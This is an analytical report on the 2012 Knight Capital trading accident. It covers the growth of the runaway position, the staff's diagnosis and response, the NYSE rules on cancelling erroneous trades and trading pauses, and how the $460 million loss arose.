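Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the NYSE called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending them, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the firm used a kill switch at 10:15. Both may have happened, because the NYSE could block Knight's orders on its own exchange but not the ones SMARS was sending to other venues. An early block by the NYSE might also explain why volume fell after 9:58, but this is a guess, because no source says when the exchange acted.

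### How fast the position grew

Knight turned 212 small retail orders into unintended net positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. The combined gross position of $6.65 billion was 1.8 times what the whole firm had reported at the end of 2011.

The averages below are arithmetic from the SEC's totals, taking 45 minutes as 2,700 seconds.

| | Total | Average per second | Average per parent order |
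|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | Over 4 million | 1,480 | 18,900 |
| Shares | Over 397 million | 147,000 | 1.9 million |
| Gross position | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million | $31 million |

Most of these shares ended up in the 33 Account, the holding account for unmatched executions. The customer in the earlier example who wanted 500 shares would have received the first 500, and the rest would have gone to this account.

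Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position. At the average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed that limit in roughly 0.8 seconds. It would have held $148 million, 74 times the limit, after one minute and more than 3,300 times the limit by the end.

The account did not grow at a constant rate and may have started slowly. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, it would have passed $2 million in 81 seconds. A $2 million limit was therefore low enough to catch the fault long before the NYSE called.

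The orders continued after the account passed its $2 million limit because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent them. To enforce the limit, a person had to know it, compare it with the account and then find a way to stop whatever was making the account grow.

The SEC noted in a footnote that certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups automatically stopped trading when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. This shutdown would not have covered Power Peg, because Power Peg was a function inside the router.

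### What the staff could see

PMON, Knight's post-trade monitoring tool, raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, according to the SEC. It also fell behind during heavy trading, including that morning, and its reports became inaccurate.

Suppose a risk manager had looked at PMON at 9:31 and seen a hypothetical $100 million in the 33 Account. To recognise a breach, the manager would have had to remember that the account's limit was $2 million. Someone who didn't know the limit might not have found $100 million alarming, since Knight handled about $24 billion of trades on a normal day. The manager would also have had to decide whether to trust the figure, because the true one might already have been quite different.

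Senior staff noticed the account, which suggests that the missing alert caused little delay at the start. They had more trouble finding out why the account was growing. The SEC found that staff could not quickly determine where the new positions came from because the account also held other types of position.

If the account had held only unmatched executions, staff could have inferred from growth of millions of dollars a second that Knight was buying and selling more than its customers had ordered. The router would have been an obvious possible cause. Because the account also held other positions, the same growth could have come from another part of the business.

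*The Knight Capital Disaster* says that staff first wrongly blamed new and experimental trading algorithms and switched them off, while the orders for the NYSE's new programme continued. Engineers then used logs to trace the problem to SMARS. The same account also says that the 2005 change had broken the code that reported Power Peg's positions to Knight's trading strategies. If that reporting had still worked, staff could have seen which orders the positions belonged to.

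The SEC did not confirm this order of events, but the story fits the Wall Street Journal's report that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the problem in their systems. In Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*, two unnamed people said staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. The sources may have meant eight different programs or the copies of SMARS on Knight's eight servers. If they meant the copies, the search had already narrowed to the right system.

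### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technicians rolled back the seven updated servers, removing the new RLP code to return to the last version that worked. A rollback is often the quickest repair because engineers don't have to understand the fault first.

The old version of SMARS had worked the previous week only because no orders carried the old Power Peg flag. By 1 August, the software had changed and some orders carried that flag.

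| Software on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Usual routing | Power Peg, with no working counter |
| New version | Usual routing | RLP code |

Before the update, Knight's servers ran the old software and received only unflagged orders. The rollback restored the old software on seven servers, but flagged orders kept arriving, so those seven began processing them with the old software, as the eighth server already was. To restore the previous week's conditions, Knight would also have had to stop flagged orders from reaching SMARS.

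If Knight spread flagged orders evenly across the eight servers, about one in eight would have started Power Peg before the rollback and all of them afterwards, so new runaway orders would have started eight times as often. The even split is an assumption, since the SEC did not say how Knight divided the orders. No source gives a time for the rollback, so it is not known whether it contributed to the peak in volume at 9:58.

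It is also unknown how much of the damage came from the rollback. The SEC wrote that the removal caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Elsewhere, it said that Knight received the 212 orders before the market opened and that they were meant for the opening auction. These statements are hard to reconcile if 212 is the full count, and the SEC did not say how many of the orders ran on the eighth server alone. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that the fault spread to "seemingly every stock on the market" after the rollback, but the SEC counted only 154 stocks.

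The rollback may also have removed the best clue. While seven servers handled flagged orders correctly and one did not, a technician could have found the faulty one by comparing them. Once all eight had the old software, they would have behaved the same way.

The rollback was a sensible guess given what the technicians probably knew, because the new software had gone live and the fault had appeared on the same morning. But Knight's staff could have limited the risk of a wrong guess without understanding Power Peg. They could have disconnected SMARS before trying the repair, or rolled back one server and watched it for a minute. Instead, the SEC found, they worked on the problem in a live trading environment while SMARS continued to send millions of orders.

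### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

Stopping a faulty system involves noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. At Knight, noticing took five minutes at most, because the NYSE called at about 9:35, with 40 of the 45 minutes still to come. If Knight's gross position grew at a constant rate, it had reached about $740 million by then, or 11% of the final total.

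The speed of the computers explains only the first few minutes, when no human response could have prevented a position of hundreds of millions of dollars. For the rest of the 45 minutes, people had plenty of time to act but had not settled on what to do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, a business-school commentary from soon after the event, put more weight on speed, arguing that the systems were so fast that there was little time to stop them once they got going.

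Diagnosis probably took up much of those 40 minutes. Repairing the system required a diagnosis, but shutting it down did not. Anyone who knew that Knight was trading far too much had a reason to disconnect, even without knowing why. The people in charge seem to have treated repair and shutdown as one task, since the firm relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such incidents and no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. It thought technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, a technician who suspected SMARS at 9:40 would have had to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to disconnect it, and perhaps also who had the authority to do so.

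The chief executive's availability may also have mattered. Joyce had knee surgery on Tuesday and returned to work on Wednesday, the day of the accident, according to the Associated Press' *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012). The news agency did not say when he arrived, and no account describes his part in the decision.

Traders at other firms assumed the last step, stopping the orders, should have taken seconds. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the research firm Aite Group said that every firm where he had worked had an "automatic kill switch" as a last resort. These comments are useful evidence of normal practice, but neither man had seen Knight's systems. The SEC did not say how long Knight took to disconnect after someone gave the instruction.

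Staff who intervene can also make mistakes, even with written instructions. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018) describes a software loop in March 2015 at NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE. While handling one order, a process got stuck in the loop and sent 212 million unnecessary messages to another program. Staff spent about 20 minutes trying to clear the messages, then decided to suspend 134 securities on Arca. But they consulted the wrong procedure in their manual and ran commands that halted those securities on every US exchange.

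### The cost of disconnecting

Disconnecting a broker over a false alarm is expensive. Bernard Donefer, a professor who studies financial information systems, told Fortune (*Why Knight won't be the only one*, 2012) that "market makers are required to stay in the market". High-frequency traders who trade only for themselves can stop whenever they feel uneasy, but according to Fortune a market maker must keep trading unless there is a major error. INSEAD Knowledge reported that Knight was a designated market maker for more than 600 securities and had to provide orders that others could trade against.

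A shutdown would also have sent Knight's customers to its competitors and left the firm unable, until it reconnected, to reduce the positions it had taken by mistake.

Still, SMARS accounted for roughly a tenth of Knight's trading, so staff could have disconnected the router and left the rest running if they had known it was at fault. Joyce later objected to proposals for market-wide kill switches because they might stop all of a firm's trading when only one area had a problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading*. His objection is reasonable for a small fault, but on 1 August a firm-wide shutdown was the only one that staff could have ordered with confidence before they traced the fault to SMARS.

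A rough calculation shows how much depended on their estimate of the danger. Suppose a needless shutdown would have cost Knight $10 million in lost business, an invented figure. Ten more minutes of the fault cost about $100 million on average, if the eventual loss of $460 million is spread evenly over the 45 minutes. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real. Shutting down now costs $10 million either way. Waiting ten minutes costs nothing if the alarm is false, but $110 million if it is real, because Knight then has to shut down anyway. Shutting down is therefore the cheaper choice when

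110*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.09.

Staff who understood the stakes should have disconnected even if they thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of a real fault. But suppose they believed that ten minutes of the fault would cost only $1 million. Waiting would then cost $11 million if the fault was real, and the probability of a real fault needed to justify disconnecting would rise to 10/11, or 91%. Staff who believed this would reasonably keep investigating until they were almost certain of the cause.

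Nobody has published what Knight's staff believed at 9:40, but PMON was giving them late and inaccurate figures, and they could not tell what the positions in the 33 Account were. They may well have thought they were dealing with the smaller problem.

### The NYSE's halt in 2015

On 8 July 2015, the NYSE faced a similar choice and halted trading. Allspaw (2019) contrasted the two cases to show how much hindsight affects judgements of such choices. After Knight's accident, critics said the firm should have stopped trading as soon as it knew something was wrong. When the NYSE stopped, a New York Times opinion piece called the exchange "bumbling" and, by Allspaw's account, dismissed the fault as too ordinary to justify a halt.

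Allspaw and three colleagues had sent the newspaper their own article, which it did not publish. They praised the halt as a "sacrifice decision", in which an organisation accepts a definite loss to protect something more important. They wrote that the NYSE gave up revenue and reputation because it cared most about getting the repair right and doing no harm.

The fault had much in common with Knight's. The exchange had begun installing new software on a single trading unit the evening before, according to its statement in Business Insider India's *The New York Stock Exchange just explained why trading was halted* (2015). When customers connected in the morning, their gateways (the computers that link them to the exchange) had the wrong configuration for the new software. Staff updated the gateways before the open, but the update caused more communication problems later that morning.

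The SEC's 2018 order gives the times that are missing for Knight.

| Time | Event at the NYSE |
|---|---|
| 10:45 | Internal systems begin sending alerts to several members of staff |
| 10:51 | Other trading venues begin to stop sending orders to the exchange |
| 11:07 | Senior operations staff believe that the problem is persistent |
| 11:14 | The problem has affected 22 of 25 primary trading units |
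| 11:17 | Managers join a conference call under the exchange's incident procedures |
| 11:27 | The president orders a full suspension |
| 11:32 | Trading stops |

Senior staff at the exchange took 22 minutes to conclude that the problem was persistent, ten more to begin the call, ten to decide and five to act. The total was 47 minutes, two more than Knight took, even though the exchange had automatic alerts, an incident procedure and a president who could give the order.

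Allspaw's contrast is therefore weaker than it looks. He wrote that the NYSE had halted "in abundance of caution", but by the time it decided to halt, most of its trading units had been having trouble for at least 13 minutes. The SEC also found that in the meantime the NYSE had negligently continued to label its quotations as automated when many customers could not reach them. The exchange settled without admitting or denying the finding.

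His account of the decision itself is better supported. The NYSE said in its statement that it suspended trading because customers were still reporting unusual behaviour, not because it had found the cause. It then cancelled all open orders and restarted its systems. The halt lasted 3 hours and 38 minutes, according to *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday* (Lorenzetti, 2015). Investors could trade the same stocks on other exchanges throughout, so the halt was less disruptive than its length suggests. Knight's customers also had alternatives, and on 1 August people involved told the Wall Street Journal that they had received instructions to send their orders elsewhere.

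The similar delays had very different consequences because the faults did different damage. The NYSE's fault kept customers from reaching its quotations, but it did not cause the exchange to acquire billions of dollars of shares. Knight's fault kept increasing its gross position, and at the average rate a ten-minute conference call would have added almost $1.5 billion.

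## Why were trades cancelled in only six stocks?

US exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades. Cancelling all of Knight's 4 million unwanted executions would have erased nearly all of its loss, but the NYSE cancelled only some of the trades in six stocks and let the rest stand. Under the clearly erroneous rule, which governs such cancellations, whether a trade counted as a mistake depended on its price. In an event as large as Knight's, a trade qualified only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price, and most of Knight's trades were much closer than that.

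### How the 30% cut-off came about

The NYSE's version of the rule was Rule 128. The exchange rewrote it after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 600 points in about five minutes that day and then quickly rebounded, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades afterwards, as PLANSPONSOR reported in *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). In an approval order in the Federal Register (2010), the SEC linked the handling of those trades to further uncertainty and confusion, and concluded that exchanges needed clearer rules and less discretion.

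The NYSE explained its new version of the rule in a June 2010 filing, which the journal printed as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010). The table shows how far from the reference price a trade had to be before the exchange would cancel it. The figure for five to 19 stocks comes from a parallel rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers.

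| Stocks affected within five minutes | Reference price | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| One to four | Up to $25 | 10% |
| One to four | Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| One to four | Over $50 | 3% |
| Five to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

Suppose a stock's reference price is $10. If a faulty program buys only that stock, the exchange cancels its purchases at $11 or more. If the program buys 20 stocks at once, the exchange cancels its purchases of that stock only at $13 or more. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so Knight got less protection than it would have for the same mistake in one stock.

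The NYSE ruled out appeals for large events, arguing that they could involve so many trades that the market needed a final answer immediately. It did not separately justify the wider cut-off. One likely reason is that when many stocks move together, officials cannot easily tell a faulty program from a real change in the market. Cancelling trades in 154 stocks would also disrupt far more people than cancelling them in one.

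In a large event, officials could still work with other exchanges to choose the reference price and the period to review, which could be longer than five minutes. They then had to cancel every trade at least 30% away from the reference price and could not use a lower threshold.

Before the 2010 changes, the rule let officials use different percentages in "unusual circumstances" and cancel trades in extraordinary market conditions if they thought a fair and orderly market required it. The changes removed both powers and kept an exception only for faults in the exchange's own systems. The NYSE proposed deleting "use or" from the phrase "use or operation" to make clear that the exception did not cover faults in a user's systems. SMARS was Knight's system, so the exception did not apply.

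### Was the amended rule still in force?

The SEC had approved the changes only as a pilot, which it extended several times. The latest extension was due to end on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's accident. If the pilot had lapsed, the old rule would have returned and officials would have regained their discretion.

The NYSE applied on 20 July for another extension, to 4 February 2013, according to the Federal Register's notice (2012). Such changes normally take effect 30 days after filing, but the SEC waived the delay and made this one effective from the filing date.

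The notice is dated 1 August 2012, the day of the accident, but this was almost certainly a coincidence. The NYSE had applied 12 days earlier, and the SEC also issued a notice on 1 August extending the exchange's trading-pause rule.

It is also unclear how much Knight would have gained from a lapse. Under the old rule, officials could have cancelled more trades but would not have had to. That rule also had a special provision for volatile market openings that could raise the cut-off to as much as 90%, which was part of the reason the NYSE wanted to remove it. If officials had applied this provision on 1 August, they might have cancelled even fewer trades.

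### The six stocks

The NYSE reviewed trading in about 140 stocks. By 3:55 p.m. it had announced that it would cancel trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price, WGBH (2012) reported, so the opening price was the reference price. Mondo Visione published the cut-offs. Dividing each cut-off by 1.3 where the price had risen, or by 0.7 where it had fallen, gives the reference price in the last column.

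| Security | Trades cancelled | Implied reference price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | At or above $4.68 | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | At or above $3.22 | $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | At or above $5.71 | $4.39 |
| Quicksilver Resources | At or above $5.91 | $4.55 |
| E-House (China) | At or below $3.30 | $4.71 |
| Reaves Utility Income Fund rights | At or below $0.0497 | $0.071 |

The six securities were five stocks and one set of rights, which let their holders buy new shares for a limited time. WGBH listed the last entry as the fund itself, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *NYSE Busting Many Of Knight’s Really Bad Trades* (2012) listed it as a right, which better fits its price of a few cents.

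Wizzard had the most extreme price. It closed at $3.50 on 31 July and reached $14.76 the next morning. The NYSE cancelled trades at $4.68, which was 30% above the reference price of $3.60, but let trades at $4.67 stand because they were only 29.7% above it.

Suppose Knight bought 100 Wizzard shares at each of three prices. The SEC did not publish Knight's individual trades, but the stock's price shot up, which suggests that Knight was buying. Late in the day the stock was at $4.20.

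| Price Knight paid | What happened to the trade | Knight's loss on 100 shares at $4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.67 | It stood | $47 |
| $4.68 | The NYSE cancelled it | $0 |
| $14.76 | The NYSE cancelled it | $0 |

The cancellation rule protected Knight from wildly wrong prices, but not from buying too many shares at moderately wrong ones. As a result, Knight lost nothing on the purchase with the worst price but lost money on a much less extreme one.

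Even within the six stocks, many trades probably stood. According to 24/7 Wall St., Quicksilver's price went above $6.00 early in the day, which is only about 2% above its cut-off of $5.91. If it did not go much higher, the NYSE cancelled only the trades near the top. About 9 million Quicksilver shares changed hands that day, but no source reports how many trades in the stock the exchange cancelled.

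### Why most trades fell short

The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by more than 10%.

| Group | Number | Share of the 154 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks in which Knight made unintended trades | 154 | 100% |
| Price moved more than 5%, Knight over 20% of trading | 75 | 49% |
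| Price moved more than 10%, Knight over 50% of trading | 37 | 24% |
| NYSE cancelled some trades | 6 | 4% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts, and the last row assumes that all six securities were among the SEC's 154. If they were also among the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10%, the other 31 had no trades that reached the 30% cut-off.

These figures also overstate how far the typical trade was from a normal price. A stock that rises 12% has many trades on the way up at 2%, 5% or 8%, and only the last few are near 12%.

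Knight's loss supports the same conclusion. It was about 7% of the $6.65 billion gross position, less than a quarter of the price move that the rule required. This is only a rough guide, because the loss also depended on how Knight later got rid of the shares.

More trades would have qualified for cancellation under the single-stock cut-offs. The early price moves in Goodyear, Manitowoc and Level 3 were all between 10% and 15%. If Knight's error had affected only one of these stocks, the cut-off would have been 10% at most, so the most extreme trades would probably have qualified. Because the error affected 154 stocks, the NYSE cancelled no trades in any of the three.

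Rule 128 had the same weakness as the price cap in SMARS. It could catch an error like Mizuho's one-yen order, but it had no cut-off for quantity, and Knight's error was in the number of orders.

### Why trading pauses did not stop it

The NYSE's second safeguard against sudden price moves was Rule 80C, which required it to pause trading in a stock for at least five minutes if the price moved too far from a sale in the previous five minutes. Other exchanges would have paused too, stopping Power Peg from trading that stock anywhere in the US.

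The rule began in June 2010 with stocks in the S&P 500 and a trigger of 10%. The SEC later added stocks in the broader Russell 1000 index and certain exchange-traded funds. The NYSE then proposed adding all other listed stocks (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2011). These were mostly smaller and less heavily traded, so it proposed a trigger of 30%, or 50% for stocks under $1. The pilot covered all listed stocks by January 2012 (Federal Register, 2012).

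The pauses did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading, so for a third of Knight's 45 minutes no stock could pause, however far its price moved. According to a footnote in the NYSE's 2010 filing on Rule 128, a trade could trigger a pause only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m. The 2011 filing also refers to times of day when Rule 80C was not in effect, and it proposed no change to them.

Trading paused in only five stocks on 1 August. *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, by Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, lists them as CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. The article's source said the exchange's pause system had worked normally.

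Wizzard is not on the list, although it rose to more than four times its previous close. The price most likely jumped before 9:45, because a later jump of that size would have gone far past a 30% trigger. China Cord Blood is the only stock that appears on both lists.

Molycorp's price moved enough to pause trading in the stock but not enough to cancel any trades. It ranged from $14.35 to $17.50 in the first 45 minutes, a difference of 18% or 22% depending on which price came first. That was too small for a 30% pause trigger, so Molycorp presumably had the 10% one.

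A steady price change could also avoid a pause. If a stock rises 1.5% a minute for 20 minutes, it gains about 35%, but no more than about 8% in any five minutes, which is below even the 10% trigger. An exchange might then cancel the final trades under Rule 128 even though the price change never triggered a pause.

A trading pause could also make cancellation easier. For the trade that triggered the pause, and any others made before it took effect, the exchange used thresholds of 10%, 5% or 3% from the trigger price, even in a large event. Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, an article on the SEC's response to the accident, lists these percentages as if they applied to any mistaken trade. They applied to very few of Knight's trades, because only five of the 154 stocks paused, and the NYSE cancelled no trades in four of those five.

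### Knight asks for an exemption

On the weekend after the accident, Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the mistaken trades, according to an Associated Press story in Lincoln Daily News. The SEC refused. Joyce said on CNBC that he respected the decision but that "we would have liked to see more flexibility", because this was an error "by any definition".

He was right that it was an error, and nobody seriously disputed that. But the SEC had chosen a definition of error that ignored a trade's cause, partly to remove the flexibility he wanted.

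Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the decision at an industry conference a few months later. According to Financial Planning, she told Traders Magazine that she saw no case for making other investors share the cost of a firm's own technical errors. She said that Knight had to bear the costs itself and that the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rule.

Schapiro had already praised the rules in August, in a statement that the law firm CMS reproduced in *SEC* (2012). She said that clear rules on cancelled trades had given the market certainty and that trading pauses had helped limit the damage. Her point about certainty is well supported, because the NYSE announced the outcome the same day and said it would cancel no trades in other stocks. Her point about the pauses is weaker, because they affected only five of 154 stocks and were unavailable for the first 15 minutes.

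Traders also had to wait some hours to learn which trades would be cancelled. That morning, Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak saw a group of Goldman Sachs traders on the NYSE floor discussing which ones the exchange would cancel. The rule fixed the percentage in advance, but officials still had to choose the reference price and the review period.

### Should the exchanges have cancelled more?

The case for cancelling more trades is that it would have put everyone back where they started. Knight's customers had ordered small amounts of stock, but a fault made Knight's software buy and sell enormous amounts, and the traders on the other side received money that nobody meant to give them.

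But many of those traders had already made offsetting trades. Suppose a trader sells Wizzard shares to Knight at $4.70 and, to avoid being short, buys the same number from someone else at $4.60, earning 10 cents a share. The NYSE then cancels the sale because $4.70 is above the cut-off, but the purchase stands. The trader now owns shares that cost $4.60 and are worth $4.20, and has lost 40 cents a share without making any mistake.

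This could happen with any cut-off. A wider one affects fewer people, while a special exemption for Knight would have spread the problem across up to 154 stocks. By the weekend, the traders on the other side had also had Thursday and Friday to resell the shares or make offsetting trades to reduce their risk.

Cancelling Knight's trades would not have compensated everyone Knight had harmed, either. The SEC found that the price changes gave some market participants worse prices than they would otherwise have received and gave others better ones. An investor who bought from another investor at a price Knight had pushed up would have got nothing back.

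An exemption granted afterwards would also have given firms an incentive to gamble. A firm knows within hours whether its accidental positions have gained or lost money. If it can keep the winning ones and ask to cancel the losing ones, it has less reason to pay for good controls. The firms that traded with it could lose their gains but would have to keep their losses.

The better argument for helping Knight was that its failure might have hurt the wider market. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), by Better Markets, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Knight's loss worried regulators more than the flash crash had, because it threatened the survival of a central firm. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial regulation and used the report to attack the industry, but the concern was reasonable because Knight handled about a tenth of US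 share trading.

Even so, cancelling trades would have been a poor way to rescue Knight, because the firms that happened to trade with it that morning would have paid for the rescue, whether or not they could afford it. In the end, a group of investors voluntarily put new money into Knight.

The SEC's refusal was therefore reasonable, although the 30% figure is harder to defend. The arguments for finality don't require 30% rather than 20%, and the jump from 10% to 30% at the twentieth stock is arbitrary. But traders could look up the figure for almost two years beforehand, and changing it after the event would have defeated much of its purpose.

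### Goldman Sachs in 2013

A year later, Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake, but the exchanges decided to cancel most of the trades. On 20 August 2013, a faulty Goldman system sent many mistaken orders to the US options exchanges. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. The exchanges made their decision the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013).

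Themis, a brokerage that often criticised high-speed trading, asked why the exchanges had helped Goldman but not Knight. It suggested money might be the reason, because derivatives such as options brought in over half of the exchanges' revenue, while share trading had become much less profitable.

This theory cannot explain Knight's treatment. The stock exchanges had given up most of their discretion in 2010, so they could not have cancelled more of Knight's trades in 2012 even if they wanted its business. The theory might explain Goldman's treatment, but Themis offered no direct evidence and admitted that it might not have all the facts.

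The two markets also had different rules. The Journal reported that each options exchange had its own procedures, and officials spent hours going through the trades and telling traders which ones they would cancel. Price may also have mattered. Themis wrote that Goldman's trades took place substantially outside the prevailing market, which was not true of most of Knight's, so many of Goldman's trades might have qualified for cancellation even under a strict price-based rule.

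Themis said Goldman made more than a million trades in 20 minutes, but the passage it quoted refers to officials reviewing thousands of transactions. Themis's figure may count orders or contracts rather than trades. Neither source gives the prices needed to work out how many trades would have met the 30% test.

The comparison does show how Joyce's flexibility would have hurt others. The Journal reported that the cancellations could reduce Goldman's losses but would hurt a broad range of firms on the other side. Those firms had to wait overnight to learn which of their trades would stand. The two errors were treated inconsistently across markets, but this does not show that anyone applied Rule 128 inconsistently.

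### The rule in 2026

Exchanges now mainly try to prevent trades at extreme prices rather than cancel them afterwards. Under a system called limit up-limit down, each stock has a price band that moves with the market, and exchanges must not execute trades outside it. The SEC approved the system in May 2012, two months before Knight's accident, but it did not start until 8 April 2013, according to a later Federal Register notice. It began as a pilot and had become permanent by 2019 (Federal Register, 2019).

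The clearly erroneous rule has become much narrower as a result. FINRA's version, last amended in October 2022, applies to trades outside the exchanges, and FINRA says that it will generally follow an exchange's decision on related trades. Under this version, officials cannot review most trades made between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. The main exceptions are:

- trades in a stock that has no price band, or at a time when the band was unavailable
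- trades outside the band because of a broker's technical fault
- trades made after the stock's main exchange had halted trading
- certain trades where the reference price itself was wrong, for example after a new share issue.

The 30% cut-off for events in 20 or more stocks now applies only to trades outside normal hours and to stocks without a price band.

The exception for technical faults covers only trades that fell outside the price band. If a broker certifies that the fault was genuine, FINRA must cancel those trades. Trades inside the band stand, whatever caused them and however many there are. If a router repeated Knight's error today and bought millions of shares at prices within the bands, its owner would be left with all of them.

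## How did the trades become a loss of $460 million, and who bore it?

Almost all the trades stood, so Knight had to pay for the shares it had bought by mistake and deliver the ones it had sold. In some stocks, it probably bought and sold the same shares repeatedly and paid the spread each time. It also had to close its large positions at worse prices than it had opened them at, which probably cost far more than the spread.

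### Paying the spread

Suppose the eighth server receives one customer's order to buy ABCD and another's order to sell it. The market has just opened and the spread is still wide, with the best bid at $9.95 and the best ask at $10.05. The server never counts either order as filled, so one loop keeps buying at the ask while the other keeps selling at the bid. Each time Knight buys 100 shares and sells 100, it loses $10. After 10,000 pairs of trades it has lost $100,000, although it owns the same number of shares as when it started.

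Nanex inferred a loss of this kind from public trade records. According to International Business Times, Nanex saw pairs of Exelon trades, a buy at the ask and a sale at the bid, that lost about 15 cents a share and came about 40 times a second. If each trade was for 100 shares, roughly the average size of Knight's executions, the loss would be $600 a second, or $1.6 million over 45 minutes.

This is an outside inference that the SEC's order neither states nor confirms. The order also does not divide the loss by cause. Nanex also contradicted itself. In its explanation of the supposed test program, which Durden of the financial website ZeroHedge republished, it wrote that Knight's own market-making software had taken the other side of the Exelon trades, so Knight would not lose money on them. Nanex thought the program had stopped just before 10 a.m., but the SEC found that the orders continued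 for about 45 minutes.

Even if the 15-cent figure is right, it can't explain much of the total. Knight's accidental trades covered about 397 million shares, or 198.5 million pairs if it had sold every share it bought. At 15 cents a pair, Knight would have lost about $30 million, or 6% of the $460 million. Spreads may have been wider in less heavily traded stocks, but Knight would have had to lose an average of $2.32 a pair to account for the whole amount.

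### Closing the positions

In the table's invented example, Knight mistakenly buys 100,000 shares of one stock and sells short 100,000 shares of another. Each stock starts at $10 and returns to that price after Knight's orders stop.

| | Stock bought | Stock sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Price when Knight's orders stop | $11.00 | $9.00 |
| Average price of Knight's trades | $10.50 | $9.50 |
| Price after the market recovers | $10.00 | $10.00 |
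| Price at which Knight closes its position | $9.80 | $10.20 |
| Loss on 100,000 shares | $70,000 | $70,000 |

In each stock, Knight has lost $50,000 when the price returns to $10, before it starts closing its position. It loses the other $20,000 by closing the position quickly, because selling quickly pushes the price down and buying quickly pushes it up. The two losses add up to 7% of the $2 million gross position. Knight's real loss was also about 7% of its $6.65 billion gross position, so a loss of that size can be explained without extreme prices.

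The day after the accident, Popper similarly wrote in the New York Times that the losses appeared to have come from selling overvalued shares back into the market at a lower price. He described only the shares that Knight had bought. Nearly half of the gross position was short, and Knight would have lost money on that part by buying shares back at higher prices.

Knight lost on both its long and short positions, which did not offset each other as its normal holdings did. Its own orders tended to push up the stocks it was buying and push down the ones it was selling, and those moves reversed when the orders stopped. A 10% fall in the whole market would have cost Knight only roughly $35 million (arithmetic), because its accidental long positions exceeded its short ones by about $0.35 billion.

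### How Knight got rid of the shares

Knight cut its positions from about $7 billion to about $4.6 billion by the end of trading that same day, 1 August, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Reuters' *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch*. The $7 billion is probably the SEC's figure of $6.65 billion, rounded.

Goldman Sachs then agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, people briefed on the matter told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. None of the press reports gives its size. If Goldman bought the whole $4.6 billion, each percentage point of discount would have cost Knight $46 million, and a 5% discount would account for half of the total loss.

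Goldman was also advising Knight on its search for a rescue and was one of the largest holders of Knight's convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares, according to Bloomberg's *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012). It gained from a large discount as the buyer, but it also needed Knight to survive because it held the notes. Nothing in the reports suggests that it acted improperly.

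The date of the sale is uncertain. On 2 August Knight said it had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Knight Confesses $440 Million Loss, Seeking Alternatives (KCG, BRK-A)* (2012). If the statement was accurate, Goldman must have agreed to the purchase by then. Klein and Zeitlin (2012), in *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading*, wrote that Goldman stepped in after the SEC refused to cancel the trades. But according to the Associated Press, Knight made its request to the SEC the following weekend, when it should have had no positions left. Knight may have asked more than once, or one of these accounts may give the wrong order.

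INSEAD Knowledge called the hurried selling a "fire sale". Waiting for better prices might have reduced the loss, but Knight had little chance to wait. A post on the investor's blog Practical Stock Investing, *the Knight Capital Group (KCG) end game*, pointed out that Knight had to settle its trades within three days and that every trader on Wall Street knew it was in trouble. Some of the stocks were also hard to sell quickly. Only 15,067 shares of Wizzard had traded on the day before the accident, and the blogger estimated from a price chart that Knight had tried to buy about ten times as many, or 150,000. The NYSE cancelled the worst of the Wizzard trades, but selling the other stocks slowly would still have exposed Knight to further price changes on positions it could not afford.

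### Why the figures differ

On 2 August, Knight first reported a realised pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. In its third-quarter results in October, it reported a loss of $461.1 million from the software fault (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" matches the October one. The press often kept using the earlier figure, as the Los Angeles Times did in July 2013.

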